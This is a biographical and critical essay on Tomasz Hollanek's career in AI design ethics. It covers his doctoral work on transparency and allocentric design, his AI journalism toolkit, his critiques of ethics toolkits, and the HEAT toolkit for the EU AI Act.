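# Tomasz Hollanek: career and work in AI design ethics

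## Education, posts and teaching

Tomasz Hollanek is a design and technology ethicist at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the nature, ethics and impact of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of his writing is about the interfaces and conversational products through which people use AI. His best-known work is a 2024 paper with Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska on "deadbots", chatbots that imitate people who have died. The New York Times, The Guardian and the BBC have covered his research on deadbots, according to the AI & Society Institute's profile *Dr Tomasz Hollanek*.

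He also works with companies and policy bodies on how developers build AI. He co-developed HEAT, a toolkit for developers whose systems are subject to strict requirements under the European Union's AI Act, and chairs CAPING, a policy group that drafts guidelines for AI companions (conversational systems that people use for company or emotional support). He runs public education projects as well, several with journalists.

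### Degrees and doctoral research

Hollanek took an MA at St Andrews, where he won the Richard Dyer Prize and a place on the Deans' List of Academic Excellence, and then an MPhil and a PhD at Cambridge. His Jesus College, Cambridge, profile, *Dr Tomasz Hollanek*, also lists two Cambridge distinctions, an AHRC-Isaac Newton Trust Award and Honorary Vice-Chancellor's Scholar. According to the Cambridge AHRC Doctoral Training Partnership, he wrote his doctorate at Gonville & Caius College and defended it in 2022. In the thesis, *Allocentric Design*, he asked whether design centred on human users can also serve a world that includes more than humans.

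According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (*Tomasz Hollanek*), Hollanek's background is in cultural studies, philosophy, communications and user-experience (UX) design. UX designers decide what people see and can do in a product, and how much effort each step takes. Two 2019 publications combined these interests. "Non-user-friendly" treated UX design as a possible means of resistance, and "Speculating on Artificial Intelligence", for a conference in Milan, followed its subject from early photography to contemporary design.

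UX design and cultural studies are both relevant to AI ethics. A UX designer who makes one option easier than another is making a decision for the user, and someone trained in cultural studies would ask whose interests that decision serves. In a 2026 interview on AIhub's *The Good Robot podcast*, Hollanek argued that design is central to AI ethics and discussed how design choices embed social and political values in AI systems.

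During the PhD he held a student fellowship at the Leverhulme Centre, where he contributed to the AI: Narratives and Justice programme, according to his Psyche author page. He also joined the Centre's Global AI Narratives Project, which studied how people in different parts of the world imagine intelligent machines. His work there was largely cultural studies. With Kanta Dihal, Stephen Cave and two other researchers, he wrote a 2021 report on the Middle East and North Africa. He then contributed two chapters to *Imagining AI* (Oxford University Press, 2023), one on the same region and one comparing what "AI" means across cultures.

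He also took part in the Computational Propaganda Project at the Oxford Internet Institute and in a research sprint on the Ethics of Digitalization at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. None of the key publications on his doctoral profile comes from the Oxford project. The sprint's participants produced a 2021 report on COVID-19 and access to education.

In September 2021, while he was still a doctoral student, the website of the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris listed him as a visiting researcher in its philosophy department and its observatory for digital humanities. According to ENS-PSL's *Tomasz Hollanek* (2021), the purpose of the stay was to work with Léa Saint-Raymond on how people in the French-speaking world perceived AI at the time. The visit extended the questions of the Narratives project to another language.

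### Critical and speculative design

Jesus College lists "critical and speculative design" among Hollanek's academic interests, and both terms need some explanation.

Critical design questions the assumptions and power relations behind products instead of only making them work better. For example, a website's cookie notice might have a large, bright "accept" button and put the option to refuse two menus down. Ordinary UX work would help visitors get through the notice faster. A critical designer might reverse the arrangement, so that refusing takes one click and accepting takes five, to let visitors feel how the usual version steers them.

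Speculative design means making objects to provoke questions about possible futures, not to sell them. For example, a designer could build a convincing model of a kitchen bin that weighs the food a household throws away and deducts it from next week's grocery allowance, then show it in a gallery with a user manual and a price tag. The model would give visitors something definite to argue about before any government or company has proposed such a scheme.

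The two practices overlap, since an imaginary product can expose the assumptions behind real ones. According to a University of Cambridge profile from Hollanek's postdoctoral years, critical design methods put social justice and environmental sustainability first, and he was exploring their use in the governance, development and deployment of AI. Extending critical design beyond galleries in this way is ambitious, because changing how a company develops or deploys a system requires the company's cooperation or a law, while a designer can make a provocative object without anyone's permission.

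His work has continued to emphasise power. The Good Robot's *The Role of Designers in AI Ethics with Tomasz Hollanek* introduces him as a researcher of how established social and economic power dynamics shape technologies and design practices, often in ways that lead to marginalisation or discrimination.

### Posts at Cambridge and the Paris affiliation

The Leverhulme Centre was created with a grant from the Leverhulme Trust. Cambridge won the grant with a proposal developed with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which investigates dangers such as climate change and disease. According to a University of Cambridge announcement, the new centre was to build on the older centre's work on AI and set it in a broader context.

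On 21 November 2023 the university placed both centres, together with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, inside a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the institute was set up within the School of Arts and Humanities, with the philosopher Stephen Cave as director. Some profiles place Hollanek at the Centre and others at the Institute, which is consistent because the Centre is part of the Institute.

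By February 2023 he was a Research Fellow at the Centre. He was part of a programme on AI "for just and sustainable futures", which the universities of Cambridge and Bonn ran jointly with funding from the German foundation Stiftung Mercator. He was also a Research Associate at Jesus College in these years.

Hollanek is now an Assistant Research Professor at Cambridge, though the university's pages give different titles. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Tomasz Hollanek* listed him as Assistant Research Professor in 2026, as does the staff list of the Cambridge Ethical Design Lab, a group within the Leverhulme Centre. The university's profile still listed him as a Postdoctoral Research Fellow in January 2025, and Jesus College gives that title too.

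Hollanek's new title, Assistant Research Professor, may come from a change in Cambridge's job titles. From 1 October 2025 the university gave that title to its Senior Research Associates, who are at grade 9 of its pay scale, unless they chose to keep the old one. Research Associates, two grades lower, kept their title. The change therefore explains Hollanek's new title only if he was already at grade 9; otherwise he was promoted. In either case, the post is on the university's research track.

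Several of his regular collaborators also work at the Ethical Design Lab. Its director, Dorian Peters, is Assistant Professor of Ethical Design and was formerly the Leverhulme Centre's associate director. She spent many years as a practising designer and specialises in technology for health, learning and wellbeing (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *Dorian Peters*). Eleanor Drage, like Hollanek an Assistant Research Professor, has co-hosted The Good Robot, the podcast on which he gave his interview. Aisha Sobey, a Research Fellow in the lab, has written with him on AI companions. Yulu Pi worked with him on HEAT. Nowaczyk-Basińska co-wrote his paper on deadbots in *Philosophy & Technology*.

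Hollanek is also affiliated with the AI & Society Institute in Paris, a connection separate from his 2021 student visit. The institute studies how AI and society affect each other and tries to inform public policy. Paris Dauphine University, ENS, Paris Sciences et Lettres University and an association govern it jointly. ENS-PSL's *The AI & Society Institute* listed Hollanek among a dozen affiliated researchers in March 2026. The institute's steering committee approves each affiliate, and the programme aims to bring academics, technical experts and civil society into conversation. Like other affiliates, who have posts at Stanford, Zurich or Milan, Hollanek holds the affiliation alongside his job at Cambridge, not as a second post.

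### Teaching

Hollanek also teaches in Cambridge's computer science department, where he is an Affiliated Lecturer and covers critical approaches to designing how people interact with AI. In 2024–25 he taught *Theories of Socio-digital Design for Human-Centred AI* as additional lecturer to Alan Blackwell. The course page for 2023–24 also lists them both.

The course is an advanced introduction to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. It emphasises theory and consists of sixteen hours of lectures for up to ten master's students in computer science. The department says that experience of essay-based humanities subjects is helpful but not required, and that students will practise critical thinking, argument and long-form writing.

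Hollanek also supervises graduate students in digital humanities, sustainability leadership, and the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. The Leverhulme Centre runs an MPhil in the last of these fields.

### The journalism toolkit and work with the Pulitzer Center

Hollanek also works on public projects. On 24 February 2023, he, Drage and Peters convened an online workshop on AI and journalism, in two one-hour sessions. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Responsible Journalism* lists the guests, who included the technology reporters Karen Hao and Melissa Heikkilä, academics, civil society groups, and editors and fellows from the Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that supports journalism and education. The conveners wanted to help reporters who do not normally cover technology but now have to write about AI, as well as specialists whose job is to hold technology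 companies to account.

Lists of principles for reporting on AI already existed, and the participants did not ask for another. They wanted one easy-to-use place that would gather explanations, contacts and sources of support. Hollanek, Abdullah Safir and Raphael Hernandes then built it, again with Stiftung Mercator's money. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit* is a website with four collections:

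- Education: introductions to the main themes of AI research, and material that corrects common myths.
- Ethics: guidelines and policy documents on how to represent AI fairly and how to adopt it responsibly in journalism.
- Voices: a database of AI experts, including people from minoritised groups.
- Structures: institutions and networks that offer independent technology journalists funding or free legal advice.

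The "Structures" collection deals with the cost of investigating a large technology company and the risk of a lawsuit, problems that no list of principles can fix.

The toolkit's makers cite research showing that media portrayals of AI can reinforce gender and racial stereotypes, give the impression that AI means robots, and draw attention away from the harms of systems already in use. Their site gives four examples of good reporting, including Billy Perrigo's TIME investigation of the Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour making ChatGPT less toxic, and Johana Bhuiyan's Guardian report on language apps that put asylum applications at risk. All four concern harms, costs or risks. This fits the toolkit's stated aim of challenging the industry's account of AI, but is slightly at odds with its aim of responsible reporting on "both risks and benefits". The toolkit reached version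 2.0 in January 2025 and has a German translation.

Hollanek leads the research stream that includes the toolkit. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI, Journalism, and Communications* describes two other projects in the stream. One examines how political actors use generative AI in their communications and what safeguards elections need. The other studies how user-experience design and public communication can help non-specialists understand AI, a need the EU's AI Act has made more pressing.

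In the summer of 2025 he took this teaching to civil society groups and researchers outside Europe. The Pulitzer Center held three online "learning circles" on AI accountability, which Hollanek convened with Maya Indira Ganesh, a colleague at the Leverhulme Centre. The circle for South and Southeast Asia ran on 25–27 June, the one for Africa on 9–11 July and the one for Latin America on 23–25 July. The Pulitzer Center's *Peer Learning Circle* describes the same plan for each region. Participants met for six hours over three days and had about an hour of homework. On the first day, trainers from the Center's own AI reporting course covered the history of AI, the basics of machine learning and cases of harm reported in journalism that the Center had supported. The other two days were practical. Participants learned to use a framework for identifying harms, looked at ways of holding those responsible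 to account, from grassroots pressure to government regulation, and brought their own project ideas to a closing clinic.

The three circles were part of the Pulitzer Center's *South to South AI Accountability CoLab*, which reports that more than 100 people attended the training. As a next step, the Center offered grants of 4,000 dollars for projects that build on journalism it has supported, and announced awards in December 2025.

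## Early design theory: transparency and design beyond the human user

Hollanek's later work on toolkits, deadbots and AI companions draws on two ideas he developed as a doctoral student. In an article on transparency, he argued that engineers alone cannot make AI understandable to the public, because design normally works by hiding things. In his thesis, he asked whether design should keep the human user at its centre.

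### The 2020 article on transparency

"AI transparency: a matter of reconciling design with critique" appeared online in the journal *AI & Society* in 2020. Hollanek was responding to expert committees that wanted to open AI's "black box", a system whose workings are hidden from the people who see its results. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had named transparency as one of the marks of trustworthy AI, and the engineers' association IEEE had called for transparency standards.

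Some of this opacity comes from company secrecy. A company can protect its code, or design an interface that doesn't show users that an algorithm is at work. Hollanek cites a study in which only 24% of American college students realised that Facebook automatically prioritises some posts and hides others. Facebook could make more users aware of this by labelling the feed.

A label would not reduce the opacity that comes from the mathematics of machine learning. A machine-learning system adjusts a very large number of values until its outputs fit the examples in its training data, and those values rarely correspond to reasons a person would recognise. A bank could publish every number in its lending model and a rejected applicant still would not know the reason for the decision. Some engineers work on this problem directly. Hollanek's example is a system from MIT that answers questions about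 pictures and displays its reasoning steps as images.

He thought that both remedies might be useful, but that they treated transparency as one more feature for designers to add. He argued that design tends to hide how things are made. He took this idea from the philosopher Vilém Flusser, who held that all making involves a kind of trickery. A carpet weaver ties knots that cover the threads underneath, so that people walking on the carpet see only the pattern. Software designers likewise hide complexity so that people can use a product without thinking about it.

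Designers also build on earlier solutions without re-examining them. A sign-up form that offers two genders, for instance, can become a template for other products, which then inherit the assumption behind it. Hollanek therefore concluded that "design has always been a form of blackboxing".

Critique works in the opposite direction. Hollanek uses the word for methods from critical theory, cultural studies, critical race theory and related fields that examine the social and economic power behind an object. Discussing the artist Todd McLellan's photographs of dismantled devices, he argues that someone who takes a smartphone apart and lays out the pieces still cannot tell how it really works, or in whose interest. The transparency that matters to Hollanek includes knowing whose interests a device serves, which no engineering fix can reveal by itself.

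Hollanek illustrates the difference with YouTube. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube employee, and his team built a program that followed the site's recommendations and recorded the most common terms in the video titles. The results suggested that YouTube favoured divisive, sensational and conspiratorial videos, whereas the company maintained that recommendations reflected each viewer's interests. Chaslot did not need to see YouTube's secret code or explain the mathematics. Hollanek then asks why the system works at all, and for whom. His answer draws on Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism", in which companies turn records of people's behaviour into predictions and sell them to advertisers. On that account, YouTube benefits from recommending videos that provoke people into clicking, whether or not the videos are good for them.

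The example supports Hollanek's claim that access to the code is not what matters most. It also makes his division between engineering and critique look too sharp, since Chaslot's program was engineering, and critics needed its count of the videos before they could ask who gained from them.

The carpet example is also weak, because hiding a rug's threads does not wrong its owner, while a company that hides how it ranks the news may well wrong its readers. If all design is deception, the word no longer distinguishes these cases. Hollanek's argument about inherited templates is better because it identifies a harmful kind of hiding, which protects an unfair assumption from inspection.

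### What a developer could do with it

The article gives developers little practical guidance. Hollanek mentions interface labels and describes the ethics teams at Microsoft and DeepMind and the consultancies that audit software for bias. He asks whether critique inside a company can be more than another step in production, but does not answer. He suggests critical design and Matt Ratto's "critical making", in which people build things together to think about the social issues involved, as alternatives. He calls for research on how such practices could influence AI development. In the meantime, he says designers should become conscious of their own habits and biases, which is reasonable advice but hard to turn into specific tasks.

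Other writers on transparency offered more definite guidance. In the same year, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020) developed the concept in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* to give practical help to people working on automated decisions. In *AI and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley proposed that where nobody can make a system transparent, developers should at least let people contest its outputs. The rejected loan applicant may benefit more from a working appeal than from a diagram of the model or a critique of banking.

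In *Designing a smart electric vehicle charge point*, Alfrink (2022) describes a trial in Amsterdam of a charger he and his colleagues prototyped to explain its charging decisions to drivers. Citizens found the transparency burdensome and were mostly indifferent to the AI. They also questioned why the explanations were relevant, since they had no means of control. The team concluded that transparency cannot be reduced to a product feature. This agrees with Hollanek, but a fuller account of the power relations behind the charger would not have given drivers the control they lacked.

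Hollanek also places responsibility for change primarily with designers, which is probably too much to ask of them. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* draws on surveys and interviews with 59 people who build AI and have expertise in transparency. They had little motivation or incentive to provide transparency, had little confidence in the existing tools for explaining models, and paid little attention to social and environmental transparency. A self-aware designer working under these conditions would still need a manager, a customer or a regulator who wanted the change.

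Others made the political part of the argument both before and after 2020. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford had already asked, in *Seeing without knowing*, whether opening a black box would ever be enough to hold a system to account. Stamboliev (2024), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, argues that explainable AI, the technical field that uses simpler models to illustrate complex ones, depoliticises transparency and draws attention away from who holds power over AI. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, apply similar concerns to public services such as benefits and parking fines. They want transparency to help people shape the process behind a decision as well as understand the outcome. Hollanek later took up "meaningful transparency" in his work on deadbots.

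Whether designers can absorb critique remains unsettled. In *Critical by design?*, Mareis, Greiner-Petter and Renner call the relationship between design and critique "as ambiguous and conflicting as ever" and think it may be productive for that reason.

### Allocentric design

The article keeps the human user at the centre of design and examines what designers hide from users. Hollanek questioned that central position in his thesis, *Allocentric Design*. "Allocentric" comes from the Greek for "other", and he contrasts allocentric design with both egocentric and anthropocentric design.

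Hollanek was trying to connect two groups with little in common. International bodies on AI ethics mostly wanted technology to be human-centred, meaning intuitive, user-friendly and good for people's wellbeing. Scholars of critical design saw that ideal as a relic of the thinking that had caused the environmental crisis, and tied it to colonialism, racism and capitalism.

Hollanek begins the thesis with practice, where he holds that the search for universal solutions has itself done harm. He disagrees with the many ethicists who want to turn moral reflection into guidelines that any practitioner can adopt. He draws on Louise Amoore's "cloud ethics" and the designer Anab Jain's "more-than-human politics" to argue that designers must consider the whole system in which they work, including its effects on the rest of the planet. For a voice assistant, that would mean thinking about the mines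 and power stations it depends on as well as its user.

He then discusses two frameworks that move the human away from the centre. One is the "nature-centric" practice of the architect and designer Neri Oxman, who works with organisms at the scale of a building. The other is the theorist Benjamin Bratton's idea of "terraforming", which concerns the planet as a whole and which Hollanek treats as a way of decentring the human in geopolitics. In the later chapters, he discusses Arturo Escobar, an advocate of Indigenous and non-Eurocentric approaches to design, and the Polish novelist Olga Tokarczuk, whose work leads him to consider the role of storytelling.

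### Silkworms as partners

Hollanek presented the idea to general readers in an essay for the online magazine Psyche, *A human–silkworm collaboration shows the way to sustainable design*. The essay's subtitle describes allocentric design as working with animals and algorithms as "full partners in the engineering process". ArtsJournal reprinted a passage from Psyche, apparently from the same essay, under the title *Maybe Human-Centric Design Isn't The Best Way To Design?* The passage presents the rise of AI as a chance to form less extractive relationships with other organisms.

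Oxman's Silk Pavilions are a collaboration of this kind. Silk producers normally kill the larva inside its cocoon to unwind the thread. Oxman's team studied how a silkworm's surroundings affect its spinning and, according to Oxman's *Silk Pavilion I*, guided some 6,500 silkworms to spin flat sheets instead of cocoons. The second pavilion, six metres tall and five wide, was commissioned for an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, according to Oxman's *Silk Pavilion II*. In MoMA's *Neri Oxman*, she says the silkworms spun, pupated and completed their metamorphosis without anyone boiling a cocoon.

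The silkworms clearly did better than they would have in a silk factory, though "full partners" is a generous description. The MIT Media Lab credits the silkworm with acting as both designer and construction worker, but people chose the project, built the frame and arranged the conditions that kept the insects spinning flat, and the silkworms could not refuse to take part. It would be more accurate to call this a much kinder form of farming, which would be reason enough to imitate it.

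Paola Antonelli, a curator at the same museum, told Dezeen that true interspecies design may be impossible because human designers see the world from a human point of view. She still finds the term useful for work that tries to dismantle the hierarchy between people and other species. Allocentric design is likewise easier to defend as an aim than as something designers can fully achieve. The "partners" claim is even harder to defend for algorithms. Oxman could benefit the silkworms by letting them live, but it is unclear what would similarly benefit a recommendation algorithm.

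### Science within a plural outlook

Hollanek wanted his framework to accept many ways of knowing while keeping "scientific objectivism", which he considered indispensable for finding the causes of the climate crisis and acting on them. He claims two kinds of pluralism, and whether the framework can do both depends on which kind he means.

Epistemological pluralism holds that there are several valid ways of knowing. Suppose the fish disappear from a river. A hydrologist measures the oxygen in the water, while the people who live there regard the river as a relative to whom they owe care. A designer can use both accounts, because the measurements help explain what killed the fish and the kinship bears on what people should do next. But if the accounts disagree about what killed the fish, the designer has to choose, and Hollanek's reason for keeping science implies choosing the measurements.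 This gives science more authority than other ways of knowing on questions of cause.

Ontological pluralism holds that there are several realities, not just several views of one. Objectivism, as people usually understand it, holds that a fact about the climate is the same for everybody, so it is hard to see how objectivism can be merely a part of ontological pluralism.

Tokarczuk's work makes the combination harder to sustain. In late 2020 she launched the Ex-centrum Project with the magazine *Polityka* and a literary centre in Wrocław, and invited Polish thinkers and artists to coin words for a future seen from outside the usual centres of power. Her own contribution was "ognosia", a way of understanding the world as a connected whole, including "non-causal, extra-logical chains of events", which are of little use to a climate scientist. The political scientist Roman Kuźniar called her theory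 "anti-rationalist", and some younger activists found the project elitist because it had begun with well-known intellectuals.

Hollanek answered these critics in an essay for the AI Now Institute, *Beyond Human-centrism in Olga Tokarczuk's Ex-centrum Project*. He denied that Tokarczuk was anti-scientific, but defended her mainly on political grounds. Poland's government had just objected to the term "gender equality" in a European Union document on AI and human rights. The document was based on the idea of human dignity. Hollanek argued that people have never ascribed dignity equally, so a "human-centric" policy depends on who counts as fully human. He thought Tokarczuk's stories could lead people to include more groups in that category at a time when Poland's government was trying to restrict it.

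This is a good reason to read Tokarczuk, but it doesn't make ognosia a reliable guide to causes. The thesis's claim seems right in a modest form, in which scientists establish what is happening and many other kinds of knowledge help people decide what matters and who has a say.

### Designers in the 2026 interview

By the time of his interview with The Good Robot, Hollanek was describing design as "a form of compromise". He criticised the more radical critical designers for rejecting usability altogether, which makes their work of little use to practising designers and can turn it into something elitist that people see only in galleries.

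Hollanek still objects to the idea that a good product is always smooth. In human-centred design, which he traces to Don Norman's work, designers start from what people need instead of what technology can do. They also try to remove friction, but Hollanek thinks some friction is valuable because it makes people stop and think. He is particularly concerned about AI assistants and companions, whose obedience may give users unrealistic expectations of other people. One idea from a workshop he ran with Aisha Sobey was "recurring consent", under which a service would ask users several times, not only at sign-up, whether they wanted to continue.

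Eleanor Drage, one of the hosts, pointed out that people already find repeated consent requests irritating. Hollanek agreed that there was no easy answer. His students had suggested showing users information about a system during the few seconds it takes to generate a reply. This would not add to the wait, but users might learn to ignore the information as quickly as they learned to ignore cookie notices.

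When asked how designers could become more critical, Hollanek cited Philip Agre, a computer scientist who argued in the 1990s that people in his field should read the humanities to notice what they were treating as knowledge. Hollanek calls the result "epistemic humility", which means recognising that one needs other people to learn things that one's own experience and training will never teach. At Cambridge he can assign critical texts to computer scientists. A company's product team is unlikely to read them, which is one reason ethics toolkits exist, though he finds that many toolkits reduce ethics to a checklist.

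Hollanek wants designers to bring in people who are usually absent when companies make decisions, including affected communities and civil society groups. These people need to know enough to argue back, so he sees AI literacy more as understanding risks, legal rights and ways to seek redress than as learning to use AI at work. The "others" he named in the interview were all human. This aim is narrower than partnership with silkworms and algorithms, but unlike the 2020 article, it gives developers a practical step, which is to find the people a system will affect and talk to them before building it. Hollanek warned that these conversations can easily become extractive, and he wants designers to learn to run them with differences in power in mind.

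## From criticism of ethics toolkits to building one

An AI ethics toolkit is any document, website or product meant to change how people design, deploy or govern AI so that the social results are good. Examples include checklists for engineers, decks of cards and long PDFs. Companies, governments and universities have produced so many that researchers now publish surveys of them. Hollanek had already objected to universal guidelines in his thesis. In 2024, when he was already building a toolkit himself, he reviewed those surveys and criticised most of the toolkits.

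### The 2024 review

Hollanek published *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* in the journal *AI and Ethics*. He compared the findings of earlier surveys covering many toolkits, then looked closely at a few unusual ones. He concluded that most toolkits reduce ethics to box-ticking, which limits the change they can bring about.

The surveys showed that toolkits consistently left out some values, notably solidarity and environmental sustainability. Many toolkit makers also assumed that a technical fix could solve an ethical problem. They borrowed terms such as "participatory design" (designing a product with the people it will affect) without giving the context a company would need to do it properly.

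Other researchers found similar problems. *Fostering responsibility in digital solutions that operate with or without AI*, a review of 56 tools from 2015 to 2021, reports that coverage of principles ranged from 0% for environmental sustainability to 83.8% for transparency. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) found that toolkits mostly present ethics as technical work for individual practitioners, even when they call for wider involvement. An engineer who follows such a toolkit may find a serious harm but lack the power to delay the launch.

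Hollanek preferred toolkits informed by feminist theory, critical design and posthumanism, which questions the special status of human beings. In his 2024 extended abstract for the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, he writes that the makers of these toolkits recognise that ethics is inseparable from politics. He elsewhere cites a feminist example, the *Intersectional AI Toolkit*, which collects zines and code for artists, activists and engineers. Zines can introduce people outside the industry to the politics of AI, but using them won't produce the documents that regulators want.

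He advised toolkit makers to draw on more ethical traditions, including feminist and Indigenous ones, and to treat ethics as collective work that covers business decisions as well as design. A toolkit, he said, should structure ethical discussion without implying that it is ever finished. He wants companies that invite outsiders to take part in design to consider who holds power over whom. He also warned against overselling what any toolkit can do.

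In the same year, Hollanek and Maya Indira Ganesh examined four toolkits on diversity and inclusion in a chapter for Neves and Steinberg's *In/Convenience* (2024). The toolkits came from a Berkeley business school, the Women's Forum for the Economy & Society, the World Economic Forum and the Aspen Institute. Hollanek and Ganesh credited the toolkits' makers with recognising that inclusion involves much more than correcting biased data, but all four toolkits addressed people who already had a say in AI development, not the people most likely to suffer from it.

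They also thought the toolkits made difficult work sound too easy. The Berkeley playbook, for instance, offered "quick wins" and promised to explain bias without jargon. The makers had consulted critics of the industry such as Safiya Umoja Noble, but Hollanek and Ganesh worried that turning radical criticism into friendly corporate advice would tame it. Their concern is plausible, but they studied the toolkits without observing companies use them, so they could not show whether an easy start leads people to harder work or lets them stop early.

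### Why a critic built a toolkit

Hollanek's decision to build a toolkit seems to conflict with his earlier argument that toolkits tend to oversimplify ethics. He had raised the problem himself in a November 2023 talk at CRASSH (2023), a humanities research centre in Cambridge, where he asked how one could ethically design an "ethical design toolkit".

Hollanek and Ganesh answer the objection in their chapter. They disclose that one of them is designing a toolkit for the EU's AI Act, and argue that the toolkit format can be kept if users get satisfaction not only from marking tasks as complete. They say the toolkit should present legal compliance as a starting point, follow each task with suggestions for going further, and keep awkward questions in view.

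The reply is reasonable because companies covered by the Act have to produce documents with or without a toolkit, and a better toolkit could at least make them think about better questions in the process. But the reply also sets a standard for Hollanek's own toolkit, which has to help busy companies complete these documents without reducing ethics to a documentation exercise.

### The law and the toolkit

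The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These include systems used in recruitment, law enforcement and biometric identification. Their developers have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, and monitor the systems after release.

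The High-risk EU AI Act Toolkit, or HEAT, is a free web application that guides developers through these duties. Hollanek built it with Eleanor Drage, Yulu Pi, Dorian Peters, Selen Yakar and Ammagamma, an Italian AI company. Stiftung Mercator, the Leverhulme Trust and the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna funded the project, with the regional money supporting Ammagamma's work. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *In-depth EU AI Toolkit*, the main intended users are product managers, who oversee development, though engineers, data scientists and business leaders should be able to use it too. The centre also says the toolkit is especially for small and medium-sized companies.

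*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes HEAT's ethics as "pro-justice". It draws on feminism, anti-racism, disability justice and related movements to interpret vague parts of the law. Much of this involves asking who gains or loses power when a company introduces a system. For example, a hiring program could pass every statistical test for equal treatment of men and women and still leave applicants with no way to challenge a rejection.

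HEAT has seven sections, which its makers call "spaces":

1. **Business, team, principles.** The team examines its own make-up and values, defines the problem it wants to solve and justifies using AI.
2. **Impact, risk, mitigation.** The team identifies possible harms and plans how to manage them.
3. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team consults people with an interest in the system and involves them in its design.
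4. **User-centred design.** The team works on accessibility, transparency, consent and ways for people to seek redress.
5. **Data governance.** The team documents how it collects and processes data, including how it complies with the EU's data protection law.
6. **Model governance.** The team records how it trained the model and chooses fairness metrics, which are numerical tests of how a system treats different groups.
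7. **Evaluation and care.** The team monitors the released system and responds to incidents and complaints.

Each space contains tasks with an explanation, a reason for doing the task, a link to the relevant part of the Act and a list of people to involve. Most tasks also have a form to fill in. The team can export its answers as a PDF to use as compliance records or in a future audit.

The designers began with a sequence of phases but dropped it because a system's effects keep changing after a team has assessed them. With a checklist, a team might complete its risk assessment and never look at it again. In HEAT, a team that reaches data governance has to revisit the harms it listed in Space 2 and consider whose data is missing and who can see the data it holds.

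### A hiring tool in HEAT

If a small company wanted to sell supermarkets a program that ranks job applications, the Act would require it to document the program's intended purpose, but not to show that using AI was a good idea. With HEAT, the company would first ask whether using AI was a good idea.

The company would start by defining the problem and considering whether inequality contributes to it. If store managers take three weeks to read applications, the cause may be too few managers. The company would then describe what the AI would do and compare it with the best existing methods, such as a short trial task that every applicant completes. It would also look up past failures, such as the Amazon tool Hollanek and Ganesh mention that discriminated against women's CVs, and would need to explain how its own program would avoid the same problem.

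At the end of this exercise, the company might decide not to build the program. HEAT calls this an "exit door" and gives real examples, including a company that chose not to make a recommendation engine for a gambling product. This is probably the toolkit's best idea, since a company is unlikely to cancel a project if it starts assessing the risks after committing its budget. The exit door is also easy to get around, because the people answering the questions usually want to build the product.

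If the company goes ahead, it would identify everyone with a stake in the program. This would include the store managers who use it, the applicants subject to its decisions and, less directly, regulators and civil society groups. The Act encourages companies to involve these people but does not require it. Hollanek and colleagues consider it essential because developers cannot know every way their product might affect others.

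HEAT describes several levels of involvement. In a consultation, the company might interview applicants about a prototype. With inclusion, applicants would have some influence over the finished program. In a full collaboration, a long-term partner such as a disability organisation could help decide what the program was for. HEAT recommends paying outside participants and considering whether they can disagree, refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. Someone waiting to hear about a supermarket job could hardly feel free to refuse its request, so the company would do better to recruit participants elsewhere.

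According to CMS, a law firm, Article 10 of the Act requires the training data the company uses to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. HEAT adds a task on power, in which the team considers who designed the system, who benefits and who loses out. This matters for hiring because even an accurate record of past hiring decisions can preserve managers' prejudices.

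The Act requires the company to keep monitoring the program after release. Rejected applicants can complain to a market surveillance authority and may have a right to an explanation, but the Act does not guarantee them compensation. Under HEAT's guidance, the company would appoint a Complaint Oversight Officer and let applicants complain to it directly, receive a response and seek redress. If several applicants reported that the program ranked them low because of a gap in employment during an illness, the company would need to return to its list of harms, examine the data and perhaps change the program.

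HEAT also exceeds the Act's requirements in other areas. Environmental impact assessment is voluntary under the Act, and HEAT includes methods for calculating a system's carbon footprint. An optional exercise asks teams to imagine the environment as a user of their product, which gives them a quick way to try the allocentric design of Hollanek's thesis.

The authors also describe accessibility for disabled people as largely voluntary under the Act. This understates the law, because Article 16 requires high-risk systems to meet the accessibility rules in two existing EU directives. HEAT still adds useful material on invisible disabilities and testing with people of different abilities.

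### Working with Ammagamma

Ammagamma contacted the Cambridge centre in late 2022, when its academics were already planning a compliance tool of their own. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two teams met online every week and held two two-day workshops in person. The academics wrote most of the content, while the company built the application and contributed examples from its own projects.

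They also recruited an advisory board that included lawyers, engineers, disability specialists and feminist data scientists. Twelve members commented on an outline, and a group of 23 made 177 comments on a working prototype. The board supported the idea of the exit door and pushed for the toolkit to cover working conditions across the AI supply chain.

The teams disagreed most clearly about how to mark progress. The original plan left out any way to mark a task complete, because ethical work is never finished. The industry team pointed out that companies have deadlines and limited staff, and everyone agreed that an endless toolkit would put people off. They compromised by showing progress with colour, without ticks or percentages. Colour suggests completion less strongly than a checklist does, but a manager in a hurry could easily treat a coloured task as finished.

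The industry team also worried that one toolkit would not suit every business. The released version therefore lets companies edit a copy, remove sections that don't apply to them and fill in standard answers for use across projects. These features make HEAT more practical, but they also let a company delete the parts on justice and paste the same statement of values into every project. Most of the ethical approach that distinguishes HEAT from an ordinary compliance tool is optional.

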